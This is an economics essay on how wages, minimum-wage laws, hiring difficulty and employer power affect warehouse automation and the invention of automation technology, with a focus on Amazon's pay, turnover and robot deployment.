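An inventor who expects warehouses to be short of workers should therefore put more money into the arm and less into the scanner, which is worth less when fewer people are there to use it.

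A goods-to-person system can raise the value of workers at a site that is growing fast and save labour at a site with steady orders. If there is plenty of work at 30 cents an item, a system that doubles each picker's speed also doubles what the ninth picker adds. But if the warehouse has only 1,000 items an hour to pick, eight pickers with the system can pick them all and a ninth adds nothing.

In most standard models of economic growth, new technology raises the marginal product of labour, so scarce labour slows progress. Acemoglu found that scarce labour tends to speed progress in models like Zeira's, where machines take over tasks from workers. He also showed that a minimum wage above the market wage can have the same effect as a shortage of workers, provided that employers still want fewer workers at higher wages once technology has adjusted. Total output can fall even when technology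 improves, because fewer people have jobs.

### Where the engineers come from

A minimum wage can change how many skilled people are available for research. *How Minimum Wages Affect Automation and Innovation in a Schumpeterian Economy* (Chu, Cozzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which high-skilled workers can produce goods, invent better products or automate existing production. In the model, a higher minimum wage reduces the employment of low-skilled workers. The effect on innovation and automation then depends on the elasticity of substitution between low-skilled and high-skilled workers in production.

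If that elasticity is below 1, firms with fewer low-skilled workers also need fewer high-skilled workers in production. Those high-skilled workers move into research, so both automation and innovation increase. If the elasticity is above 1, firms replace low-skilled workers with high-skilled workers drawn from research, so both automation and innovation decrease.

A warehouse can't easily replace pickers with engineers, but robot makers hire engineers from the whole economy, so a national minimum wage would also affect them through how other employers respond. Chu and colleagues think the elasticity of substitution between low-skilled and high-skilled workers in the United States is probably above 1, in which case a higher minimum wage would slow automation. The effect in their simulation is small. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 10% higher minimum wage reduces the labour used in automation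 research by about 1.5%.

They also tested the model on Chinese manufacturers from 2000 to 2013. They estimated an elasticity of about 2.5 and found that a 10% higher minimum wage in a firm's city went with about 2.6% fewer automation patents. The elasticity is uncertain because they used the local minimum wage in place of low-skilled workers' pay, which the data did not include.

Haichao Fan, who co-wrote the patent study, also worked on the study that found higher minimum wages led Chinese firms to import more robots. The two results are compatible. When pay rises in a city, its factories may buy more foreign robots while its own inventors, whose costs have also risen, do less research. The patent result shows how inventors respond when pay rises in their own city, not how they respond when their customers have to pay higher wages.

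### Customers' wages and automation patents

*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies that design machinery and sell it in many countries file more automation patents when low-skilled wages rise in those countries.

The researchers first decided which patents count as automation. Patent offices give every patent detailed technology codes. For each code in machinery, the researchers calculated the share of English-language applications at the European Patent Office that contained words such as "robot", "numerical control" or "labor", or used "automatic" in certain combinations. They labelled a code as automation if its share was in the top 5%, which meant above 48%. Every patent with such a code counted as an automation patent, whatever its own wording.

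This method covers warehouse equipment. The code for storing articles in warehouses qualifies because 58% of its applications contained one of the keywords, and the percentages for the robotic arm codes are even higher. The method covers only machinery, so it misses inventions that consist purely of software, such as the vision models that later helped Vulcan recognise items in a bin.

The next step was to estimate what each inventor's customers pay their workers. The researchers had hourly labour costs in manufacturing for 41 countries, but not a list of each inventor's customers. They used the countries where the inventor had patented machinery between 1971 and 1994 as a guide to where it sells, since companies rarely pay for a patent in a country where they expect no sales. After giving larger economies somewhat more weight, they calculated

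$$w_i = \sum_c \kappa_{ic}\, w_c$$

where *w_c* is the low-skill labour cost in country *c*, *κ_ic* is that country's weight for inventor *i*, and the weights add up to 1. If a company has half its weight in Germany, and wages are similar in all its markets, a 10% rise in German wages raises the wage that its customers pay by about 5%. The weights come from before the study period, so companies could not change them in response to later wages.

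The main analysis covers 3,236 companies from 1997 to 2011. In its stricter versions, Hémous and colleagues compared companies from the same country in the same year. Siemens and Bosch, for instance, both operate under German taxes and German economic conditions, but their foreign customers may face different wages. The researchers related patents to wages two years earlier, to allow time for research. Their estimates of the effect of a 1% rise in wages fall in these ranges:

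| Whose wages rise by 1% | Change in automation patents | Change in other machinery patents |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled workers | +2.2% to +5.3% | +0.3% to +1.7% |
| High-skilled workers | −1.6% to −4.5% | −1.5% to +0.3% |

A 10% rise in low-skill wages would increase automation patents by roughly 20% to 50%, an elasticity of about 2 to 5. Nearly all the estimates for other machinery are statistically indistinguishable from zero. This difference is strong evidence that wages matter, because a boom in customers' orders should have led the same companies to invent more machines of every kind.

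*Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, from the University of Zurich, points out that installing and operating automated machines often takes highly qualified people. When those people earn more, the machines become more expensive to use, which explains the high-skill result.

The effect of high-skill wages also limits how much a general pay rise can encourage automation. Together, the two effects mean that a 1% rise in everyone's wages would change the number of automation patents by between −0.6% and +2.4%, depending on the version of the analysis. Inventors respond mainly to the gap between low and high pay, so a pay rise for pickers alone should encourage warehouse robots more than one that also goes to the technicians who maintain them.

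The effect of higher wages on invention can also grow over time, because inventors learn from one another's work. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent 10% fall in high-skill pay relative to low-skill pay in every country. In the simulation, automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points over the study period, and more than half of that increase came from inventors building on earlier inventions. Buying a new robot has less of this cumulative effect.

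Patents are an imperfect measure of progress because a patent on a gripper counts the same whether thousands of warehouses use the gripper or none do. The main analysis also ends in 2011, the year before Amazon bought Kiva, when few warehouses had mobile robots. It uses factory workers' wages, though the results were similar when the researchers used labour costs across the whole economy.

### Germany's Hartz reforms

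Germany provided a test of what happens when low-skilled labour becomes relatively cheaper. Between 2003 and 2005, the government's Hartz reforms deregulated temporary work, reduced benefits for the long-term unemployed and subsidised the wages of people who had trouble finding jobs. From 2003, low-skilled labour costs stagnated while high-skilled labour costs kept rising.

If the theory is right, companies that sell machines in Germany should then have invented less automation. Hémous and colleagues left out German companies, which the reforms could have affected in other ways, and compared foreign companies by how much of their market was in Germany. From 2005 to 2010, automation patenting grew about 27% less at companies with a tenth of their market there than at companies with none. Automation patents also fell relative to other machinery patents at companies with more of their market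 in Germany.

The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its size looks too large. In the 2024 draft of their paper, the researchers compare it with a predicted 30.8% fall in automation patents. They get that prediction by multiplying the 12.3% fall in German low-skill pay relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world, by an elasticity of 2.5. But the prediction applies to a company that sells only in Germany. A company with a tenth of its market there would see relative pay fall by about 1.2% and should produce only about 3% fewer automation patents, roughly a ninth of the measured effect.

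Something besides wages probably contributed, possibly the recession of 2008 and 2009, since the gap between the more and less exposed companies began to close after 2010. The reforms are therefore reasonable evidence that cheaper labour discourages automation research, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

### Minimum wages and American patents

Nain and Wang's brief for the Cato Institute covers federal and state minimum-wage increases in the United States from 1987 to 2017, which averaged 13.4%. They counted patents that contained words such as "automatic", "mechanize" or "robot" and compared the two years before each increase with the two years after. Larger increases led to more automation patents by companies headquartered in the state, but the number of other patents did not change.

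Nain and Wang checked whether local economic conditions could explain the result by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. Automation patents rose only on the side where the minimum wage went up. Minimum-wage increases imposed by the federal government had a similar effect. The response was concentrated in industries with many minimum-wage workers or a lot of routine work, and it came mostly from small manufacturing and information companies.

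*The Effect of Labor Cost on Innovation* (Nain and Wang, 2019), an earlier draft of this research, instead reported that companies' innovation declined after minimum-wage increases, though it declined less among companies whose technology reduces the need for unskilled labour. Both versions found that automation inventions did better than other kinds, but they differ on whether these inventions increased or only declined less. The evidence for an increase is therefore weaker than the 2025 brief alone would suggest.

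Two years is enough time to finish and patent an idea that engineers are already working on, but not to develop something like Vulcan from scratch. Hémous and colleagues also found the largest effect after two years, and suggested that companies may speed up existing projects instead of starting new ones. Higher pay may therefore bring forward improvements to existing robots more reliably than it leads to new types of robot.

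### One region's pay and a world market

Companies that make warehouse robots usually design them for customers in many places. A pay rise in one state changes the average wage their customers pay very little, so it should change their research very little. The method that Hémous and colleagues used gives a rough idea of the size. On average, the United States made up 21% of an inventor's market in their data. Suppose one state accounts for a seventh of that, wages are similar everywhere and high-skill pay stays the same:

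| Where low-skill pay rises by 10% | Share of the inventor's market | Increase in automation patents |
|---|---|---|
| One American state | 3% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| The whole United States | 21% | 4% to 11% |
| Every country | 100% | 20% to 50% |

Local wages affect robot purchases much more strongly than they affect invention. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a 10% higher state minimum wage raised robot adoption by the state's factories by about 8%. A state can therefore affect how many robots its warehouses buy, but it has little influence on which robots are developed. A low-paying warehouse in Alabama can buy a robot that exists partly because wages are high in Germany and Japan.

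Some evidence suggests that local pay influences invention more than the table implies. Nain and Wang found a difference between neighbouring counties, which should hardly exist if every inventor served a world market. Hémous and colleagues also cite Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020), who studied a German policy that settled immigrants in particular places and found that local companies invented less automation technology where the supply of workers grew.

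Many small manufacturers design machines for their own factories or for nearby customers, so they have good reason to care about local wages. Companies such as Boston Dynamics and Locus lack that reason because they design one robot and try to sell it to as many warehouses as possible.

### How faster invention would change the wait

If pay rises in most of a robot maker's markets, the effect on invention could matter more than the direct effect on purchases. By the earlier formula, a warehouse buys a robot after ln(*B*/*w*)/*d* years, where *w* is the labour cost, *B* is the break-even cost and *d* is the rate at which *B* falls. Higher pay raises *w*, and if it also leads to more invention, it raises *d* too.

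Suppose a warehouse's full labour cost is $24 an hour, and labour costs rise by 10% at all warehouses. Break-even costs were falling by 8% a year. To get an upper limit, suppose also that 20% to 50% more patents make break-even costs fall 20% to 50% faster.

| Robot's break-even cost today | Years until purchase without the pay rise | With the pay rise, invention unchanged | With the pay rise and faster invention |
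|---|---|---|---|
| $30 an hour | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| $60 an hour | 11.5 | 10.3 | 6.8 to 8.6 |

If a robot is already nearly worth buying, higher pay speeds up adoption more through its direct effect than through extra invention, which would probably come too late to matter. Patenting takes about two years to respond to higher pay, and new products take longer. If a robot is still far too expensive, the direct effect brings adoption forward by only about a year, while faster invention could bring it forward by up to another three and a half years.

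The true effect on invention is probably smaller than this, because many patents never make a robot cheaper and picking arms also depend on general computer vision research. But the example still changes the argument between the two views of automation, because higher wages could shorten the time until a better picking arm exists even if no realistic wage would make today's arm worth buying.

### Whether Amazon is an exception

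Amazon designs robots for its own warehouses, so the wages that matter to its research are largely the ones it pays. Hémous and colleagues make the same point about any company that automates its own production, since its "customers" are its own sites. Amazon can use its payroll to work out what saving an hour of labour is worth, while a robot maker has to guess what other companies would pay for it.

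Amazon's size gives it an unusually strong incentive to invent labour-saving machines. By the earlier estimate, its workers spend nearly 58 million hours a year stowing items by hand, so each extra dollar in their full hourly cost adds about $58 million a year, enough to pay for a sizeable research team. For a company that stows 10 million items a year, the same dollar adds about $41,000, which wouldn't pay for one engineer. So if pay influences the invention of warehouse robots anywhere, it should at Amazon.

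Amazon is less of an exception when pay rises in only one state. It can use the same robot in all its similar buildings, so the rise affects its research only in proportion to the hours its employees work there. A pay rise at all its warehouses would have a larger effect.

Amazon's pay could also have a limited effect on automation at other companies through its inventions. Its engineers have published detailed accounts of how its Vulcan robot works, and other robot makers can learn from them, much as the inventors in the patent data built on one another's work. But robot makers can't copy designs that Amazon has patented, and other warehouses can't buy a robot that Amazon keeps for itself.

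Rapid growth in orders could have raised both Amazon's pay and its research, so it is hard to tell whether higher pay led to more research. The patent studies deal with this problem by comparing many companies whose wages changed for different reasons, but Amazon has no close match, because no other company runs warehouses on its scale and designs its own robots.

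## Whether pay or the difficulty of hiring matters more

Economists usually think of labour in terms of its price, but managers often say they want robots because they can't fill jobs. In a 2021 survey cited in *Pandemic-Related Trends in Warehouse Technology Adoption*, every warehouse operator reported moderate or significant trouble hiring and keeping workers. If a shortage of applicants can lead a firm to automate even when pay hasn't risen, wages alone won't fully explain why warehouses buy robots.

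### When a shortage is really about pay

A warehouse that can't fill its jobs at $18 an hour might fill them at $21. Its managers would call this a labour shortage, but the break-even rule already covers it, because the firm should compare the robot with a worker who costs $21. Some of Amazon's shortages looked like this. Del Rey reported in *Leaked Amazon memo warns the company is running out of people* that Walmart was offering some experienced workers as much as $25 an hour in California's Inland Empire, a large cluster of warehouses east of Los Angeles. Amazon's average starting wage in the US was then a little over $18.

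When hiring takes time, a shortage of workers affects the value of a robot separately from pay. A robot that costs $30 an hour is more expensive than a worker who costs $24, but it is better than an empty workstation if the work earns the firm $40 an hour. Suppose a job is vacant a tenth of the time. A robot that did the job all year would save $24 an hour for nine-tenths of the year and earn $40 an hour for the rest, an average of $25.60, which is still less than its $30 cost.

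The difficulty of hiring adds fairly little to the value of a robot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) put job openings in transport, warehousing and utilities at 7.3% in 2021 and 4.1% in 2025. If those were the shares of time that a job stood empty, the robot would be worth $25.17 an hour in 2021 and $24.66 in 2025. The end of the pandemic hiring shortage would then have reduced the robot's value only about as much as a 2% pay cut. But shortages in some places were much worse than the average.

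A firm may also leave jobs unfilled because paying new hires more would mean raising pay for all its existing workers. Hiring difficulty then affects automation more than the posted wage suggests, as the worked example below shows.

### How often workers leave

The official figures combine warehouses with transport and utilities:

| Year | Job openings | Quits per month | Layoffs and dismissals per month | All departures per month |
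|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.3% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 6.8% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 2023 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | 4.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| 2025 | 4.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

Departures of 4.0% a month add up to 48% a year, close to the 49% turnover that Schmidt reported for 2021. Schmidt's figure therefore appears to describe the same broad category, and may not accurately reflect turnover in warehouses alone.

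Turnover at some large warehouse operators is far higher. In *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) studied a Fortune 500 company whose warehouses lost 11 of every 100 workers each month, or 132% a year, mostly because they quit. Amazon's turnover was 123% in 2019 and 159% in 2020, according to Del Rey. Internal documents described in *Amazon keeps losing employees and it’s costing the company billions* (Smith, 2022) suggest that only one in three people Amazon hired in 2021 stayed 90 days or more.

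The finance team at Emanuel and Harrington's company estimated that each new hire cost $1,950 in training, drug testing, badges and administration. Spread over 2,000 hours of work a year, that cost adds the following to each hour:

| Yearly turnover | Recruitment and training cost per hour worked |
|---|---|
| 48% (the broad sector in 2025) | $0.47 |
| 132% (the Fortune 500 company) | $1.29 |
| 159% (Amazon in 2020) | $1.55 |

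Payroll taxes and benefits added about 30 cents to each dollar of wages at the company, or about $5.40 an hour at a wage of $18. They therefore raised the full cost of labour much more than turnover did.

The $1,950 leaves out the work that a warehouse loses while newcomers learn. Emanuel and Harrington found that productivity was 1.7% higher for each extra month of average tenure among a warehouse's workers, though better warehouses may also keep people longer. Engadget's *Amazon’s attrition costs $8 billion annually according to leaked documents* reports Amazon's own, much larger estimate of turnover costs, which covers its consumer operations worldwide. That total includes managers, so dividing it by the number of warehouse workers would overstate the cost of replacing a picker.

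### A raise that pays for itself

Higher pay can solve a hiring problem without giving the firm more reason to automate. The company Emanuel and Harrington studied set a minimum base wage of $15 an hour at all its sites during the pandemic. About half of its warehouses already paid that much, and the others had to raise pay by $0.50 to $2. The researchers compared the two groups before and after the change. A $1 (5.5%) raise cut departures by 48% and unexcused absences by 18.6%, and increased the number of boxes moved per hour by 5.7%.

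Because each worker did more after the raise, labour cost about $3.44 per box both before and after it. A robot that replaced 4,000 hours of work before the raise would replace only about 3,780 afterwards, but each hour would cost more, so the robot would save almost the same amount. The company also spent less on recruitment, and those savings covered about 47 cents of every $1.30 that the raise cost in wages, taxes and benefits.

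The productivity result is less certain than the fall in departures. When Emanuel and Harrington randomly reassigned the raises among warehouses in a statistical check, 12% of the reassignments produced a productivity increase at least as large as the actual one. But a separate $2 raise at one warehouse before the pandemic had a similar effect, with monthly departures falling from 19.6 to 11.9 per 100 workers and productivity rising by 16.1%.

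These gains depend partly on paying more than other employers. If every nearby warehouse gave the same raise, workers would have less reason to stay at this one or to worry about losing their jobs. A raise across the whole market should therefore encourage automation more than a raise at a single firm.

### Amazon's forecast that it would run out of workers

In mid-2021, Amazon staff predicted that if nothing changed, the company would "deplete the available labor supply in the US network by 2024". Del Rey published the internal research in June 2022. The staff used factors such as household income and distance to estimate how many people might work at each site. They expected Amazon to exhaust the supply of workers around Phoenix by the end of 2021 and in the Inland Empire by the end of 2022.

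High turnover explains how a company could run out of people to hire in a large country. At 159% turnover, Amazon had to make 159 hires a year to keep 100 jobs filled. It needed 6.7 applicants for each hire, so those 100 jobs required about 1,065 applications a year.

The staff described six "levers" that could delay the shortage, including pay and automation. They estimated that each extra dollar on Amazon's minimum wage would enlarge the pool of potential workers by 7%, and that a $1.50 raise would give the company three more years of hiring, as would reducing turnover to its 2019 level. Meeting Amazon's goal of using automation to raise warehouse productivity by 25% by the end of 2024 would delay the shortage only slightly.

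This is surprising, because a 25% rise in productivity would let Amazon handle the same orders with a fifth fewer workers, and returning to 2019 turnover would have cut yearly hiring by a similar amount, about 23%. The likely explanation is timing. Higher pay and automation were alternative remedies in the long run, but Amazon could raise pay within weeks, while it expected to reach the full productivity gain only at the end of 2024, when the hiring pool would be nearly empty.

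Longer hours were another possible remedy. Amazon's warehouse staff averaged about 27 hours a week in 2020, and the researchers calculated that 10% more hours would have avoided 118,000 hires. They also wanted the company to consider the supply of workers when choosing new sites.

An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2022) that the document "doesn't represent the actual situation" and that hiring was going well. The staff's models correctly predicted 94% of the areas that were badly short of workers before a sales event in June 2021. But by April 2022 Amazon said it had too many workers in some places.

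The forecast national shortage did not happen. In October 2026 Amazon announced plans to hire more than 300,000 people for the holidays, 20% more than in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season* (2026). But the forecast assumed "business as usual", and Amazon has since raised pay and the whole sector now has fewer unfilled jobs, so the lack of a shortage doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

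Amazon kept planning to automate after hiring became easier. *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (Fox and Shorey, 2025) describes New York Times reporting on Amazon's plans to automate 75% of its US warehouse and logistics operations, which could eliminate or avoid as many as 600,000 jobs by 2033. A shortage of applicants may have made Amazon more interested in robots, but it can't be the only reason.

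### When one more worker raises everyone's pay

In a monopsony, an employer must raise pay to attract more workers, and so has power over wages. This can happen even with many employers, because changing jobs takes time and effort.

Suppose a warehouse attracts about 4% more workers for each 1% it raises pay (a labour-supply elasticity of 4). It pays everyone the same wage, and it can buy robots that cost $24 for each worker-hour they replace. At $19.20 an hour, 100 people will work there. To attract one more, it has to raise everyone's wage by just under 5 cents, to about $19.25, which adds about $4.78 an hour to the pay of the first 100. The 101st worker therefore costs about $24.03 an hour, slightly more than a robot.

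If *w* is the wage and *ε* is the labour-supply elasticity, the next worker costs

$$w\left(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

If the elasticity of labor supply to the warehouse is 4, hiring one more worker costs 1.25 times the wage. The warehouse stops hiring when that cost reaches $24, the cost of a robot, which happens at a wage of $24 ÷ 1.25 = $19.20. It uses robots for the rest of the work, although a $24 robot would look like a mistake to someone who compared it only with the wage.

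A minimum wage can reduce the number of robots in this situation. If the law sets a floor of $22, the warehouse has to pay its first 100 workers $22 anyway. It can then hire everyone else who is willing to work at $22 without raising anyone's pay further, so each of them costs less than a robot. If the warehouse has enough work for 300 people, the results are:

| Minimum wage | Workers hired | Workers replaced by robots | Total cost per hour |
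|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | $6,720 |
| $22 | 172 | 128 | $6,856 |
| $25 | 0 | 300 | $7,200 |

At $22, the warehouse stops hiring at 172 workers because attracting one more would again require raising everyone's pay, which would bring the cost of that extra worker to $27.50. Above $24, every worker costs more than a robot, so the effect reverses and the warehouse automates everything.

The example assumes that robots can do all the work, that the warehouse can buy any number of them at the same price, and that the amount of work is fixed. It also assumes that better pay doesn't make people work faster, and that $22 attracts just as many people when other employers have to pay it too. In reality, fewer would come, because a legal minimum also makes rival jobs more attractive. A new wage floor would mainly affect future purchases, because a warehouse that already owns its robots has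 paid most of their cost and has little reason to replace them with people.

### How much power warehouse employers have

Emanuel and Harrington's results suggest less employer power than an elasticity of 4 implies. They found that departures fell by about 8.7% for each 1% rise in pay. They double this figure to get the labour-supply elasticity, on the assumption that pay affects recruitment as much as departures. The earlier raise at a single warehouse gave a smaller response of 3.2%. If robots cost $24 per worker-hour replaced, a firm would stop hiring at these wages:

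| Labour-supply elasticity | Wage at which the firm stops hiring |
|---|---|
| 4 (the worked case) | $19.20 |
| 6.4 (the single warehouse) | $20.76 |
| 17.4 (the company-wide minimum) | $22.70 |
| No employer power | $24.00 |

A minimum wage can reduce robot purchases only if it falls between the wage in the table and $24. At the company in the study, that range would be between $1.30 and $3.24 wide. It could disappear if managers counted the extra boxes that better-paid workers move, because the firm would then gain nothing by holding pay down. But the finance team did not count this benefit, so the company may have acted as if it had more to gain from low pay than it did.

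On average, the company employed only 1.9% of the warehouse workers in its metropolitan areas, so a dominant employer could have more power than it did. Emanuel and Harrington found that pay affected departures less where there were fewer warehouse jobs or competing employers, which fits this idea.

Researchers disagree about Amazon's effect on local pay. The New Republic described a comparison by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, in which warehouse workers in counties without an Amazon warehouse earned about 12% more than those in counties with one. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, disputes that Amazon dominates these job markets, noting that one of the counties, Mercer County in New Jersey, had almost 3,000 job advertisements in February 2020.

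Lower average warehouse pay in counties where Amazon operates doesn't prove that employers have the power to hold down wages. Amazon may choose counties where warehouse pay is already low, or it may hire many beginners, which would lower the average without cutting anyone's wage. But a large number of job advertisements doesn't rule out that power either, since Emanuel and Harrington found some employer power in markets with roughly a hundred warehouse employers. A minimum wage could therefore reduce warehouse automation, but probably only if the increase is modest and one employer is unusually important in the area.

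### Holiday peaks

A warehouse can dismiss temporary workers in January, but it pays for a robot all year. The $250,000 robot from the earlier example costs $76,351 a year. If a warehouse used it on two shifts for only a ten-week peak, the robot would replace 800 hours of work at about $95 an hour.

Amazon's temporary workers earn an average of $20 an hour in the 2026 season. If taxes and other costs add 30%, they cost $26 an hour, and the robot would have to be in use for about 37 weeks a year to be cheaper. A 10% pay rise would reduce that to 33 weeks. Realistic changes in pay can therefore lead a warehouse to automate work that lasts most of the year, but they won't make robots worth buying just for the holidays.

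It makes sense for many warehouses to use machines for the steady work and people for the peak. This may explain why a company can automate heavily and still hire large numbers of people each autumn. But Amazon's 300,000 jobs include permanent positions, and the company wants some of the temporary staff to stay. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires* that seasonal employees who work at least 30 hours a week will get healthcare from 1 January.

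Temporary workers became less attractive during the pandemic because staffing agencies raised their fees as pay was rising. Some operators responded by hiring more people directly. Robots could replace temporary workers only if the warehouse could rent the robots for a few weeks or use them for the rest of the year.

### Recessions and tighter immigration

In a recession, job applicants become plentiful, but employers rarely cut hourly pay. If pay drives automation, a warehouse operator with steady orders should therefore keep buying robots, but if hiring difficulty drives it, the operator should buy fewer. If automation depends mainly on whether the technology is ready, neither pay nor hiring difficulty should matter much, and the operator should keep buying whatever works.

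Most warehouses would also lose orders in a recession, so robots would have less work and save less money. A general fall in robot purchases would therefore fit all three accounts. Only firms whose orders held up could help distinguish between the accounts.

Tighter immigration should increase automation whether pay or hiring difficulty drives it. The loss of workers would first push up wages in a competitive market, but not in the monopsony example. If a fifth of the potential workers left the area, 80 people would work at the warehouse for $19.20. Attracting another would still cost $24, so the warehouse would keep pay the same and use robots to replace the other 20. This resembles what happened after the Bracero programme ended, when tomato growers mechanised and researchers detected no effect on farm wages. The warehouse can do this only if a suitable robot is available at $24. Otherwise,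 it has to raise pay or turn work away.

Evidence from the pandemic mostly counts against the view that difficulty hiring drives automation in the short run. *Pandemic-Related Trends in Warehouse Technology Adoption* drew on interviews with 45 operators and industry experts between 2020 and 2022. Operators said that rising wage and turnover costs had shortened the payback periods for automation. Yet most relied on bonuses, higher pay, flexible schedules and new groups of recruits, such as older people and veterans, while improving the software they already had. Few made major investments in machines, because future demand was too uncertain and many contractors could eventually pass some of their higher labour costs on to clients, which reduced their gain from automating.

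Hiring then became easier. Between 2022 and 2025, the job openings rate in the broad sector fell from 6.8% to 4.1%, and the monthly quit rate fell from 3.0% to 2.2%. Gutelius and Theodore had suggested in 2019 that employers might stop looking for technical fixes when hiring got easier. But Amazon kept automating, and expected to more than double its number of robotic arms during 2026. Average warehouse pay also kept rising, by 5% in the year to June 2026. These facts fit the pay and readiness accounts better than the hiring account. However, one fast-growing company is weak evidence about the industry, and Amazon may have started some of these projects when workers were scarce.

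The United States tightened immigration in 2025, but the sector's figures show no sign of a general labor shortage that year. Job openings fell slightly, quits stayed the same, and monthly hiring slowed from 4.1% to 3.8% of employment. Weaker demand for workers could have hidden a fall in supply, and national averages would also not reveal local shortages where warehouses employ many immigrants.

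Hiring conditions may be changing again. The October edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) shows 569,000 more job openings and 320,000 more quits across the economy than a year earlier. If warehouses find it harder to hire in 2027 while pay grows no faster than before, a rise in robot orders from firms with steady sales would be good evidence that labor shortages affect automation independently of pay.

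## Firms that raised pay while automating

Amazon has raised its American warehouse pay many times since 2018 and has installed hundreds of thousands of robots over the same years. This overlap does not establish that higher pay drives automation, because pay and robot numbers can rise together for several reasons. Amazon had also bought the robot maker Kiva for $775 million in 2012, six years before it set a company-wide minimum wage.

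### What Amazon pays

Amazon introduced a minimum wage of $15 an hour for all its American workers on 1 November 2018, including part-time, seasonal and agency staff. According to Amazon's *New $15 minimum wage is effective beginning this November 1* (2018), more than 250,000 employees and 100,000 seasonal workers would benefit. In April 2021 the company moved its autumn pay review up to the spring and promised more than 500,000 operations workers raises of 50 cents to $3 an hour, as GeekWire reported.

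Amazon's official minimum was still $15 an hour in September 2022, when *Amazon, facing union votes, raises average starting pay for front-line jobs* (Day, 2022) reported another raise. By then, warehouse workers generally earned more than the minimum. Amazon put the range for front-line jobs at $16 to $26 an hour and raised average starting pay from $18 to more than $19 (Amazon, 2022).

Amazon has paid full-time operations staff a starting wage of at least $20 an hour since 27 September 2026. That is $1 more than before and over 17% more than three years earlier, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon raises minimum pay for warehouse workers to $20 an hour* (2026). ABC News' *Amazon increases minimum starting hourly wage for full-time core operations employees* (2026) reports that their pay averages nearly $24 an hour, or more than $32 with benefits. The averages for the two previous years come from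 Amazon and from Molero (2025), in *Amazon Investing Over $1b to Raise Pay, Lower Health Care Costs*.

| Date | Lowest starting pay | Average pay | Average with benefits | Pay needed to match $15 in November 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | $15 | – | – | $15.00 |
| September 2022 | $15 | – | – | $17.70 |
| September 2023 | about $17 | – | – | $18.30 |
| September 2024 | – | over $22 | over $29 | $18.80 |
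| September 2025 | $19 | over $23 | over $30 | $19.30 |
| September 2026 | $20 | nearly $24 | over $32 | $19.90 |

The last column uses the official consumer price index, except that the 2026 figure assumes prices rose 3% in the latest year. If they rose by more than about 3.5%, Amazon's $20 floor is worth less than the $15 floor was when the company introduced it. The floor has hardly moved in real terms in eight years, and it now covers only full-time staff in core operations. Actual starting pay rose in real terms for part of that time. It averaged $19 in September 2022, well above the $17.70 needed to match the original $15 after inflation.

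A company choosing between a worker and a robot compares pay with the price of the robot, whereas inflation-adjusted pay shows whether workers are better off. Amazon's average pay with benefits rose from about $29 to $32 an hour in two years. If robots cost the same in 2026 as in 2024, labor became about a tenth more expensive relative to robots, which strengthened the case for buying them regardless of consumer prices.

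### Robots and staff

Amazon employed 575,000 people worldwide when it announced the $15 minimum wage. The next table combines Amazon's published robot counts for 2019 and 2022, a 2023 estimate from Silicon Canals, and 2025 figures from *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* (Shibu, 2025).

| Date | Robots | Employees worldwide | Robots per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
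| End of 2019 | over 200,000 | about 800,000 | 25 |
| Mid-2022 | over 520,000 | about 1.52 million | 34 |
| 2023 | about 750,000 | about 1.53 million | 49 |
| Mid-2025 | 1 million | about 1.56 million | 64 |

Until 2022, Amazon was adding both robots and people. Since then the number of robots has roughly doubled while the number of employees has barely changed. Amazon added about 130,000 robots a year before mid-2022 and 160,000 a year afterwards, a smaller change than the halt in workforce growth. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, gave only a vague figure for the latest robot count, well over a million and perhaps 1.5 million, which is about the same as the number of operations staff.

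The average Amazon building had 1,000 employees in 2020 but only 670 in 2024, the fewest in 16 years, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by The Washington Times (2025). This fall exaggerates the effect of robots, because at least some of it came from Amazon opening smaller "last-mile" sites, the delivery stations where drivers collect parcels (Fortune, 2025). If every building had 1,000 workers and Amazon then opened delivery stations with 200 workers each, the average would fall to 670 once the stations made up 41% of all buildings, even if no existing warehouse had lost a job.

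The same analysis found that packages shipped per employee rose from 175 in 2015 to about 3,870 in 2024. This 22-fold increase is too large to have come from warehouse robots alone. Much of it probably reflects parcels that other companies used to ship, because Amazon left most of its deliveries to UPS, the Postal Service and other carriers in 2015 and has since built its own delivery network.

Amazon's cost estimates for its pay raises show no sign that robots have greatly reduced the total amount of human work. The company said that a raise of at least $1.50 an hour in 2024 would cost more than $2.2 billion, and that a $1 raise in 2026 will cost more than $1.5 billion. Each estimate implies about 1.5 billion hours of work a year. The comparison is rough, because the figures are rounded and may cover slightly different groups of workers.

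### What Amazon planned

The best evidence of Amazon's intentions comes from internal documents, which Weise (2025) reported on for The New York Times in *Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots*. Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item the company picks, packs and delivers. Executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped robots would let Amazon sell twice as many products by 2033 without expanding its American workforce, which would otherwise have to grow by more than 600,000 people.

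These are avoided hires, not dismissals. The company's American workforce was almost 1.2 million, so the planners apparently thought that doubling sales without the extra robots would take only about 50% more people. Output per worker would rise by about a third without the extra robots and double with them.

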